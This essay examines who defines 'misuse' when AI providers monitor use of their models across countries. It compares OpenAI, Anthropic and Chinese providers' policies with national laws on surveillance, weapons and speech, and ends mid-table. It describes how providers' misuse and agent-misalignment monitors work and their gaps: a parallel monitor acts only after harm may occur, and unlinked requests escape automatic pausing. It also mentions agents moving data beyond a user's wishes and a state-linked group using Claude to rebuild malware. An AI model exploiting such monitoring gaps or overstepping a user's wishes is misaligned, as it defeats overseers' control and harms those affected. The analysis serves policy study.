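# Who defines misuse when AI systems monitor other AI systems across borders

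## How AI systems monitor the use of other AI systems

An AI misuse monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that examines the use of another AI system and flags or blocks some of it. Providers are the companies that run AI models and give others access to them. They use monitors to enforce their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have described their monitoring in some detail. Both are American companies with users in many countries.

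AI companies automate monitoring because of the volume of use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's monitors must process trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024.

"Misuse" means use that some rule-maker forbids. The rule-maker may be the provider, the user's government, the provider's government, or the government of the people the use affects, and these do not all forbid the same things. A monitor that flags misuse therefore always applies somebody's definition, and whose definition it applies matters a good deal when states disagree about surveillance, weapons or speech.

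### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a company in Japan asks an American provider's model to turn a known flaw in an office network device into a working attack, to find out whether the company's own devices are vulnerable. Security teams and intruders both do this work routinely, so it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. The request would go through roughly the same stages at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the details differ.

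The first checks run while the model is still writing its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a fast classifier model that determines only whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. The engineer's message concerns cybersecurity, so it goes to the second tier. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these resemble the activations that precede harmful output, the system stops showing text to the user until another check has finished.

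The second tier is a model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason about safety rules. It classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. OpenAI uses this system to restrict activities such as chained exploit development (linking several software flaws into one attack) for anyone outside its programme for vetted security workers.

A provider can also intervene without refusing. If one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce malware or spam, the system can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The engineer might then get a more guarded answer instead of a refusal. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation.

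Monitors can also look for patterns across many exchanges. A single request to test a network device is weak evidence of misuse, but forty such requests across several accounts, each aimed at a different company's equipment, would be much stronger evidence. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses "hierarchical summarisation", in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to identify accounts of concern. Anthropic applied the method to "computer use", in which the model operates a computer itself, and had people review the flagged users before acting against them.

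Unlike the earlier stages, this one needs stored data. OpenAI's *Your data* says abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, are kept for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model for the same purpose. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that a system cannot connect them if it discards each exchange immediately.

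Other signals, such as location, payment and ownership, concern the account and have little to do with what the user typed. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* limits Claude.ai to people who are physically in a supported country and have a phone number from one. The usage policy bars stolen or fraudulent payment methods, and investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from restricted regions, including China, were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and it bars companies under such control wherever they operate. That rule would exclude the engineer's employer if it had a Chinese parent company, even if the code were harmless.

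Human investigators see only a small part of the monitored activity. They take the serious or puzzling cases, compare them with outside reports of attacks, and try to work out who is behind an account. Anthropic's policy lets it warn a user, throttle or limit access, or suspend or terminate the account. OpenAI may add monitoring, move an account to stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or impose a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is imprecise when the work is dual-use, and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* directs people who think a ban was wrong to an appeal form.

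### Who watches whose system

In the engineer's case a provider watches its own model. This is the ordinary arrangement, and it has been routine for years.

In a newer arrangement, the provider monitors an agent that someone else runs. An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands or moving files, with little supervision. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended to its customers a monitor it had first built for its own staff's agents. The monitor checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has gone beyond what the user wanted, for instance by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. It can pause or end the session, but it runs in parallel with the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Business customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams. Coverage depends on how the customer connects. If requests arrive with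 nothing linking them, the system can still raise an alert but cannot piece together the whole sequence or pause it automatically.

OpenAI calls this misalignment monitoring and distinguishes it from misuse monitoring. Misuse monitoring checks whether a use follows the provider's rules, while misalignment monitoring checks whether an agent does what the person who started it wanted. An agent that faithfully carries out a forbidden order could therefore pass the misalignment check but fail the misuse check.

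Large customers, especially banks, have objected to providers keeping their data, so Anthropic and OpenAI have divided monitoring between themselves and their customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, Anthropic runs the detection, while the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage. The customer receives the flags, and its staff decide how to interpret them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI's staff cannot read the content, but the company receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide for itself whether to act. A customer who disagrees may choose to share the content with OpenAI in order to appeal.

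Smaller businesses that build products on Claude can do some of the monitoring themselves. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* describes safety filters they can use and recommends that they warn or suspend repeat offenders. They can also send Anthropic scrambled user IDs, so that it can trace a violation to one person without learning the person's name. In all of these arrangements, the monitoring company can stop the agent or product because it runs on that company's own model.

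The exchange of alerts among several providers or states is much less developed, and is most concrete for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, among the company's tools, so a list compiled in one country already governs what a company in another detects. Anthropic compares uploaded images with known material and reports matches to the American clearing house for such cases. It reported 421 items in the second half of 2024. Sharing is looser for other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* records that the company helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards, and works with the British and American government institutes on testing. Anthropic's investigators also pass findings to authorities and other companies where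 they think it appropriate.

A standing network in which one state's alert would automatically cut off a user in another still appears to be hypothetical. Such a network would make the problem of defining misuse more acute, because each alert would be based on the sending state's definition. The receiving state could enforce a foreign prohibition without ever having examined it.

### Several states in one request

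The engineer's request involves two countries, because the user is in Japan and the provider is in the United States. If the same device also protects a hospital network in Brazil, a working attack concerns Brazil too.

The location of the servers may involve another country. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose where it stores their content from ten regions, but only three of them (the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates) also offer processing within the region. If a customer selects Japan, OpenAI stores the content there but may run the model, and temporarily hold the content, elsewhere. Account data and usage statistics may leave the chosen region in any case. A single use of the model can therefore take place in several countries, which gives each of their governments some reason to take an interest.

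*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking operation run in part by a Russian speaker. Anthropic judged its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The operators used Claude to build phishing sites and to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. They targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with others in the Middle East and Asia. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which exposed guests of any nationality who logged on. Every government whose offices they hacked would call this a crime, but a Russian state service would not if it had ordered the operation. Anthropic stopped the activity under its own rules, without having to decide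 which state's law took precedence.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's power over people, things and events, into three parts. A state can have some of these parts without the others, and this often happens with AI monitoring.

The power to make rules reaches furthest. Article 38 of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law applies the law to people of any nationality, inside or outside Hong Kong. Any legislature can write such a rule, but that does not make people abroad obey it.

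Courts hold the power to judge, and they can usually use it only when the person is in the courtroom. A British court convicted Richard Huckle, a British citizen, on 71 counts of sexual offences against children in Malaysia. The statute that allowed this required the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

Enforcement is closely tied to territory. A state may arrest people and seize property at home, but it usually needs another state's consent to do so there. AI services loosen that limit, because a government that can give orders to the provider can affect users anywhere. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the United States blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, within days of their release. American officials didn't have to act abroad because Anthropic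 is based in the United States.

Providers hold none of these powers in the legal sense, but they have contracts with their users and the ability to cut off access. A ban decided in California takes effect in Osaka within seconds, without a court or treaty. Most governments cannot enforce their decisions abroad this easily.

### What the use is, and whether anyone forbids it

Every flag a monitor raises combines a factual question with a normative one. The factual question is what the person or agent is doing and why, and the normative question is whether a rule forbids it and whose rule that is.

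Even establishing the facts of a suspected misuse is hard. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes OpenAI as admitting that translating a text, modifying code or creating a website may be innocent or abusive depending on context. More context, better classifiers, longer memory and identity checks all help to distinguish the two.

These monitoring methods don't determine which uses should be allowed, as OpenAI's own figures show. The company tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, small programs which demonstrate that a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. The gap came from OpenAI's decision to allow this help for vetted defenders but not for the general public, rather than from any change in the model's understanding of the tasks. For accounts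 it considers risky, OpenAI also refuses most dual-use cyber work that its ordinary policy permits.

In that example a single company wrote all the rules, but the gap is wider when two states write them. Suppose a user in Canada asks a model to polish a leaflet calling for Hong Kong's independence. A perfect monitor would identify the language, the argument, the purpose and the user's location. Hong Kong's law treats advocacy of secession as a crime wherever the advocate is, but in Canada the leaflet is ordinary political speech. The two governments could agree on every fact about the leaflet and still disagree about whether to block it.

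The scores that providers report for their monitors depend on the providers' own definitions of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the company's two-tier monitor caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI's taxonomy determined which cases should be caught, so a government with a different list of forbidden uses would get a different score from the same monitor.

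## What counts as misuse: four definitions

People who call some use of an AI model "misuse" may mean any of four things:

- A use is illegal if it breaks a law that some state has in force and that applies to the user or the act.
- A provider forbids a use if its usage policy, in the version then in force, rules that use out.
- A use is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, or exposes them to a serious risk of that.
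- A use lacks legitimate authority if the user has no right to do that particular thing to that particular target. The right can come from an owner's permission, the consent of the person affected, or a public mandate such as a judge's warrant.

Only two of the definitions, illegality and breach of a usage policy, rest on rules with identifiable makers. A state or a provider therefore has to write the other two, harm and lack of authority, into a rule before a monitor can act on them. A monitor can often check a request against a usage policy by reading the request alone. To check legality, it has to determine which country's law applies, and to check authority, it needs facts that seldom appear in a conversation, such as whether a network's owner agreed to a test.

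### Where the definitions come apart

Somebody who uses a model to empty strangers' bank accounts usually meets all four definitions, but any two of them can disagree.

Illegality and harm are the two most familiar definitions of misuse, and a use can meet one without meeting the other. A company in a country without a privacy law could use a model to infer from people's public posts who is pregnant or depressed, then sell the list to employers. This profiling is legal there, but people could lose their jobs because of it. In a state that makes it a crime to criticise the ruler, a teacher who uses a model to polish a peaceful letter of criticism breaks the law without harming anyone, although the ruler may consider the letter harmful.

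An adult who has an erotic conversation with Claude breaks Anthropic's rules, but the conversation is legal in most countries. Conversely, a leaflet written in Canada to support Hong Kong's independence is illegal under Hong Kong law, though no clause of Anthropic's policy clearly forbids it.

Authority differs from legality too. If only a firm's finance director may cancel supplier contracts, a junior employee who tells an AI agent to cancel one lacks authority but has probably committed no crime. A security tester with the network owner's written permission has authority but still breaks the law if the country bans the tools the test requires.

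Providers' rules forbid some harmless uses of AI while allowing others that cause harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-money gambling, which seems to include a one-pound bet between friends. They do not prohibit a shopkeeper from using ChatGPT to write advertisements effective enough to put a neighbouring shop out of business.

A warrant gives police legal authority to track a suspect's phone, but Anthropic's general policy forbids monitoring in police investigations. The policy doesn't cover the junior employee's cancelled contract.

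Whether a use is authorized does not determine whether it causes harm. A bailiff who uses a model to schedule evictions under valid court orders has authority, but the evictions leave families without homes. A volunteer who uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's server without permission, and reports it privately, may well do some good.

### Anthropic's policy and local law

The usage policy that Anthropic brought into force on 12 November 2026 draws on all four definitions, often within a single section.

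Anthropic's policy forbids users to violate applicable laws "in your jurisdiction". If a user's state outlaws something, doing it with Claude also breaches the policy, even if Anthropic hasn't changed the text. But the policy can apply to users in more than one jurisdiction at once, because Anthropic counts as users both the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. If a German company runs such a product and a customer in Vietnam types the request, each has a jurisdiction, and the policy contains no rule for choosing between them. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether a traveller's jurisdiction depends on location, residence or nationality.

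Other prohibitions apply wherever the user is. Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent by location, biometrics, online activity or associations, and forbids improving tools built for that purpose. It also forbids identifying content to censor on behalf of a government. Neither ban has an exception where local law permits or requires the activity, though Anthropic may relax its restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

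The weapons section of Anthropic's policy bans designing, producing or testing weapons outright, but bans buying, selling or transferring them only when someone does so "illegally" or evades controls such as licensing. A licensed manufacturer therefore cannot use Claude to design a rifle, but a licensed shop apparently can use it to sell one. Anthropic's June 2024 policy did not make this distinction and listed marketing and distributing weapons alongside designing them.

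Anthropic's child-safety rules define a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction". They therefore forbid sexualised material about a 17-year-old even for users in a state where adulthood begins at 16.

For high-risk uses such as medical advice and loan decisions, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the output and requires users to disclose that AI was involved. Where local law conflicts with these requirements, Anthropic tells users to follow local law, but it makes no such exception for its universal bans.

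Suppose a government orders a social network to find and remove certain political posts, and the network uses Claude to find them. Anthropic permits content moderation only if it does not serve a forbidden purpose, and censorship for a government is one. Somebody has to make the hard decision whether the scan is moderation or censorship, and a local law requiring the scan does not settle the question.

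The kind of authority that counts also varies by subject. Probing a computer system is acceptable if the owner permits it and the work is lawful. Tracking someone requires that person's consent, and a warrant does not replace it. Under the general policy, nobody's permission makes weapons design acceptable.

### How other providers define misuse

OpenAI's current policy took effect eight days after Anthropic's. It bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. The ban is not limited to illegal purchases, so read literally, it covers a hunter who asks ChatGPT for help lawfully buying a rifle. Police and intelligence work requires OpenAI's review and approval, even when a state has legally authorized it. Several of the privacy bans, such as those on inferring emotions at work and on predicting crime solely from a person's profile, closely resemble prohibitions in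 the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI applies these bans everywhere, so users in Texas are also subject to something close to a European definition of misuse.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) relies more on law. Google forbids using biometrics without "legally-required consent", so whether a use counts as misuse depends on the applicable law. It forbids tracking people without their consent whether or not the law requires it. Google may also make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, a judgement that no law dictates.

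Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, introduced new terms for its Kimi assistant on the same day as Anthropic's policy. These terms, the *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), apply only to users in mainland China; the company sends everyone else to separate terms on another site. The mainland terms divide forbidden content into "illegal" and "harmful". The illegal list includes opposing the basic principles of the constitution, subverting state power and damaging national honour. The harmful list includes gossip and "improper comments" on natural disasters. A mainland user who asks Kimi to help write a bitter post about a badly handled flood might therefore be misusing it under the harmful list, even without breaking a law.

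DeepSeek (2026), also Chinese, defines misuse largely through law, and mainland Chinese law governs its terms. It reserves the right to review users' behaviour using databases of illegal content features.

| Provider | Surveillance | Weapons | Speech | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forbids tracking without the person's consent, and building tools for it | Forbids design, production and testing; forbids sale and purchase only if illegal | Forbids deceptive campaigns, hateful behaviour, sexual content and censorship for governments | Forbids breaking laws "in your jurisdiction"; defers to local law on high-risk requirements |
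| OpenAI | Forbids unauthorised monitoring and profiling, and real-time biometric identification in public | Forbids development, procurement and use | Forbids harassment, defamation, political campaigning and lobbying | Forbids "illicit activities" without naming a state; calls its rules no substitute for law |
| Google | Forbids tracking or monitoring without consent | Names no weapons; forbids facilitating violence and access to illegal or regulated goods | Forbids hate speech, sexual content and deceptive claims about democratic processes | Forbids violating "applicable law" |
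| Moonshot AI (mainland China) | Requires a lawful basis for collecting information about others; forbids stalking | Forbids any military-related purpose | Forbids opposing the constitution's basic principles, subverting state power or harming national honour | Requires compliance with applicable law, and with Chinese and foreign export controls and sanctions |
| DeepSeek | Has no specific clause; forbids infringing others' rights | Has no specific clause; forbids promoting violence and instructions for crimes | Forbids hateful or vulgar content, and content that may embarrass or upset others | Forbids breaking laws and "regulatory policies" |

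These differences matter to users who break no law. A lobbyist may openly use Claude to draft a campaign for a bill but may not use ChatGPT to do so. DeepSeek expressly allows customers to train other models on its output, while OpenAI forbids using its output to train substitutes for its own models.

Some companies refer to so many legal systems that their rules no longer identify any particular one. Z.ai's *Terms of use* (2026), issued by a Singapore company, require users to obey the law where they use the service, as well as the laws of the United States, the European Union and other authorities. They also prohibit harming the national interests "of any country or jurisdiction". Nobody could comply with that literally, because arguing for sanctions against a state harms its interests, while arguing against them may harm another state's.

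Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026), which covers customers in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, bars content objectionable on grounds of "national harmony", without naming the nation. The company may also report breaches of any jurisdiction's laws to the authorities. Under Alibaba's *Model Governance*, users should avoid police surveillance "unless explicitly permitted", but Alibaba does not say who may permit it. Clauses this broad let the company decide what counts as misuse, since almost any political text conflicts with some state's laws or interests.

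Providers can also change their definitions by announcing new ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned advocacy for any candidate or party. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the November 2026 policy, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the year's changes as clarifications, informed by misuse the company had observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. But the relaxed rule on campaigns changes what counts as misuse, and Anthropic made that change without a vote by any legislature.

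### Should misuse simply mean illegality?

One response is to take the definition away from companies. On this view, which can be called legalism, a monitor should treat a use as misuse if and only if it is illegal. The argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor that blocks requests and triggers bans restricts what a large number of people may do.
2. Anyone who restricts the public on that scale needs public authority, meaning a recognised right to make rules for everyone, with some way for those people to contest and change them.
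3. Laws have public authority. Legislatures pass them openly, courts interpret them, and voters can replace the legislators.
4. Companies lack it. Users did not elect OpenAI's policy staff and cannot vote them out.
5. Harm and legitimate authority cannot serve as the standard instead, because people disagree about both, and laws exist partly to settle such disagreements.
6. A monitor should therefore enforce the law and nothing else.

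The usage policies give the fourth premise some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI forbid fraud and terrorism in the same documents that restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's safety reason for its rule on competing models is that a model trained on its output can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. That may be right, but OpenAI also profits from the rule, which makes it a poor judge of whether the rule is needed.

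The second premise is easier to doubt. A printer needs no public authority to turn down a leaflet, because the customer can go to another printer. Legalists reply that the comparison fails when a few companies supply the best models and all refuse the same things. That happens on some subjects but not others. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse the rifle designer, but the lobbyist whom OpenAI turns away can go to Anthropic.

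Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not specify whose law to enforce, so legalism needs another rule for cases like the Canadian leaflet. Legalism also has trouble with two other kinds of case, even when only one state is involved.

#### A law that requires repression

Suppose a state bans criticism of its ruler and requires messaging companies to identify critics and hand over their names. A company there asks a model to search its users' messages for such criticism, and one of those users asks the same model to improve an essay criticising the ruler. A legalist monitor would allow the search and flag the essay, which would help the state persecute the user.

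Anthropic's universal rules would prohibit the search. Read literally, the "in your jurisdiction" clause also makes the essay a violation. Under its policy, Anthropic "may" act against a suspected violation, so it could choose not to, but the text does not protect the writer.

Legalists can accept the result and argue that a company that overrules states is conducting a private foreign policy, and that it can leave a country whose laws it finds intolerable. Leaving keeps the company from taking part in the search, but it also takes the model away from everyone in the country, including the essayist.

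Another reply is that a sufficiently unjust statute is not really law. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued something close to this in 1946, after the Nazi period. But a monitor's provider would then have to decide which statutes are too unjust to count, and legalism was supposed to take that decision away from companies.

Legalists can also appeal to international human rights law, which is public law too and protects peaceful criticism. This reply is better because it relies on rules that states made themselves. But someone still has to interpret broad treaty language in particular cases, and legalists who make this reply give up the simple test of what the local statute forbids.

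According to the third premise, law gets its authority from open legislation, independent courts and voters who can replace their rulers. A state that jails its critics may have none of these. The argument therefore only supports enforcing the laws of accountable governments, a narrower conclusion than legalists wanted.

#### A use that no law covers

Anthropic's current policy forbids setting up networks of sites that pose as independent sources to influence the answers of AI systems. Suppose a hotel chain does this in a country with no law against it, and every claim on the sites is true. The sites still mislead travellers, who believe that unconnected reviewers agree. A legalist monitor, which counts only illegal acts as misuse, would have to ignore the operation until the legislature banned it.

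Legalists can answer that such gaps are smaller than they look. General laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection already cover many new techniques, and they would probably cover the hotel if its claims were false. Where a gap remains, legalists can argue that people should be free to do what the law does not forbid, and that a legislature may have left the matter alone on purpose. Anthropic's treatment of political campaigns gives this argument some support, because the company for a time barred its users from lawful campaign work that it later allowed.

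The argument from freedom is weaker when the harm is quick and hard to reverse. Anthropic now requires that when Claude controls equipment that could injure people, a qualified person can stop it at any time. A provider can reasonably require this safeguard before any statute does.

A moderate legalist could allow providers to make temporary rules for new dangers, provided they publish the rules and withdraw them once a legislature has decided. This drops the claim that only illegal use is misuse, but still puts law above company policy. It would work reasonably well inside one country, but legislatures in different countries will act at different times and reach different decisions, so the same temporary rule could lapse in one country while remaining in force in another.

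## Where national laws agree and differ on surveillance, weapons and speech

The choice of whose law a monitor follows matters more where the laws differ more. Nearly every state forbids private individuals to make nerve gas, so a monitor can block help with it without knowing where the user lives. But whether it is legal to request a joke about the Thai king or the design of a printable pistol may depend on the user's country.

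Laws can differ in three ways, as rules on alcohol show. If one state bans alcohol and its neighbour does not, they forbid different acts. If two states ban Sunday sales but only one exempts restaurants, they forbid the same act with different exceptions. And if two states ban sales to "minors", but one means people under 18 and the other means people under 21, they use the same word for different things.

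The obvious way to program one monitor for many countries is to give it a table of rules, with a row for each act, a column for each country, and "allowed" or "forbidden" in each cell. How well this works depends on how the laws differ.

### Surveillance

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act normally bars police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. This is software that identifies people at a distance while the cameras are still filming, such as live facial recognition. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

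The Act allows live identification for three purposes, if it is strictly necessary:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- locating a suspect in one of a list of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything.

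Each EU member state decides whether to allow these exceptions, in whole or in part, and may pass stricter laws. Suppose a police force wants an AI agent to compare live station footage with a photograph of a missing girl. With a judge's approval, this is lawful in a state that has passed a law allowing it, but it remains banned across the border in a state that has not.

The ban also does not cover shops that scan their customers' faces or police who search recorded footage. Data protection law governs the shops. The police searches fall under the Act's lighter rules for "high-risk" systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026.

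The largest gap is national security. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the military part of this exclusion on the EU's founding treaty and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to international law. But states draw the line around national security differently. Denmark's security service is part of the police, while Germany's has no police powers. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, points to the difficulty of separating national security from public security, which the Act does cover. A monitor might be unable to tell from the text of a request to track a suspected extremist whether it concerned national or public security.

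American surveillance law protects people according to their legal status and location. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires the government to get a court order before it wiretaps a "United States person" for intelligence purposes. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. To get the order, the government must show probable cause that the target is acting for a foreign power.

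Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, sets much looser rules for surveillance of foreigners abroad. It lets two senior officials approve whole programmes of surveillance for up to a year and compel American communications companies to assist. A special court reviews the programme's procedures but does not approve individual targets. Agencies may not target Americans under section 702, but they do collect Americans' messages to and from foreign targets.

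Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 for only two years, so a monitor that relied on it would have to keep track of extensions. Its distinction between Americans and foreigners is more durable, because Executive Order 12333, which governs much American intelligence work abroad, also makes that distinction and has no expiry date.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The article does not specify whether this duty extends to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, and lawyers disagree on whether it does.

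Under the American and Chinese laws, a company that receives a valid order has to take part in the surveillance. The table of rules would therefore need a third entry, "required", and the same act could be required in one column and forbidden in another. Monitoring can also create material for such orders, because an intelligence service might well want the logs that a provider keeps.

### Weapons

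States come closest to full agreement on biological and chemical weapons. More than 180 have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and more than 190 the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required every state to ban private groups from making such weapons. No country's law openly permits turning botulinum toxin into a weapon, for example.

Even so, both treaties define the weapons partly by purpose. The biological convention forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria. The chemical convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

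States have also disagreed about the scope of the police exception. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by majority vote that the exception does not cover spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russia, whose forces used such a drug to end the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, opposed the decision.

A provider can probably operate despite these disagreements. It can refuse the most dangerous requests without asking about their purpose, because few people with a lawful reason for asking need a general-purpose chatbot to answer.

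Laws differ much more on files for 3D-printed guns. In New South Wales, possessing one without official authority is a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Canada made possession a crime in 2023, but only if the person intends to use the file to make or traffic guns. New Jersey bans sending the files to unlicensed people in the state. Many other American states have no such rule, and federal law lets most adults make a gun at home for their own use.

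Suppose hobbyists in Sydney, Toronto and Houston each ask a model to correct the same design file for a pistol. Possessing the file is probably a crime in Sydney but probably not in Houston. In Toronto, it depends on what the file is for, which the request may not reveal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's general policies prohibit all three requests.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The general law of war still applies to them, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Countries have discussed specific rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers landmines and blinding lasers.

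Support for a treaty had been growing. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had done so a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate such a protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the plan was to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate"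 and to the mention of prohibitions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' more neutral *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. The states have until 2028 and have not committed to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but accepted that others might view it less favourably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

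The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any of them can block an agreement in 2028. Until then, a monitor that receives a request for code that picks a drone's targets has no specific international rule to apply, only the general law of war, national laws and the provider's policy.

### Speech

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to publicly deny, approve of or play down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years. Teaching, research, art and news reporting are exempt, so a historian may quote a denier to refute him.

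In the United States, the First Amendment to the Constitution prevents the government from punishing Holocaust denial merely because it is false or hateful. American law punishes some speech, such as threats and incitement to imminent violence, but Holocaust denial by itself is neither.

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so an American provider may refuse to write Holocaust denial for anyone. When one country forbids something that another permits but does not require, a company can comply with both laws by refusing everywhere. Users in the more permissive country then lose access to something their own law allows.

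Under section 112 of Thailand's criminal code, anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir or regent faces three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. In January 2024 an appeal court sentenced a man to 50 years over Facebook posts. Many democracies allow the same posts, so their laws differ from Thailand's partly over which acts to forbid.

The word "insult" is also hard to apply. Thai defamation law normally excuses fair comment and, in some cases, true statements, but courts do not extend those defences to section 112. If a student in Bangkok asks a model to summarise academic criticism of the royal family's finances, a monitor with an accurate entry for Thailand could still fail to determine whether the summary would break the law.

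China has content rules specifically for AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Moonshot AI's terms for mainland users repeat several of these prohibitions.

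Under the Chinese measures, a provider that finds illegal content must also stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report it. Doing this at scale would be very difficult without a monitor.

A 2024 technical document that accompanies the measures gives numerical targets. Providers should keep a bank of test questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of them. They should keep a second bank of questions that the model ought to answer, and it should refuse no more than 5% of those. The second target limits over-compliance, meaning refusal beyond what the law requires. Both targets depend on someone sorting the questions correctly, and people can easily disagree about what phrases such as "damages the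 country's image" cover.

In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) studied more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Chinese measures, and found that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once. This can happen even within one country.

### Sexual material involving children

Among types of content, national laws agree most clearly on child sexual abuse material. More than 170 states have joined a UN protocol, adopted in 2000, that requires them to criminalise producing and distributing it. Companies in different countries can use shared lists of known images partly because recordings of a real child's abuse are illegal almost everywhere and no serious political movement defends them.

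The agreement weakens when no real child is involved. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that merely appeared to show children, because producing them had harmed no actual child. Congress passed a narrower law in 2003. Japan's child-protection law covers only depictions of real children, so manga falls under the country's general obscenity law. The table below simplifies the position in four countries.

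| Material | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or film of a real child's abuse | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
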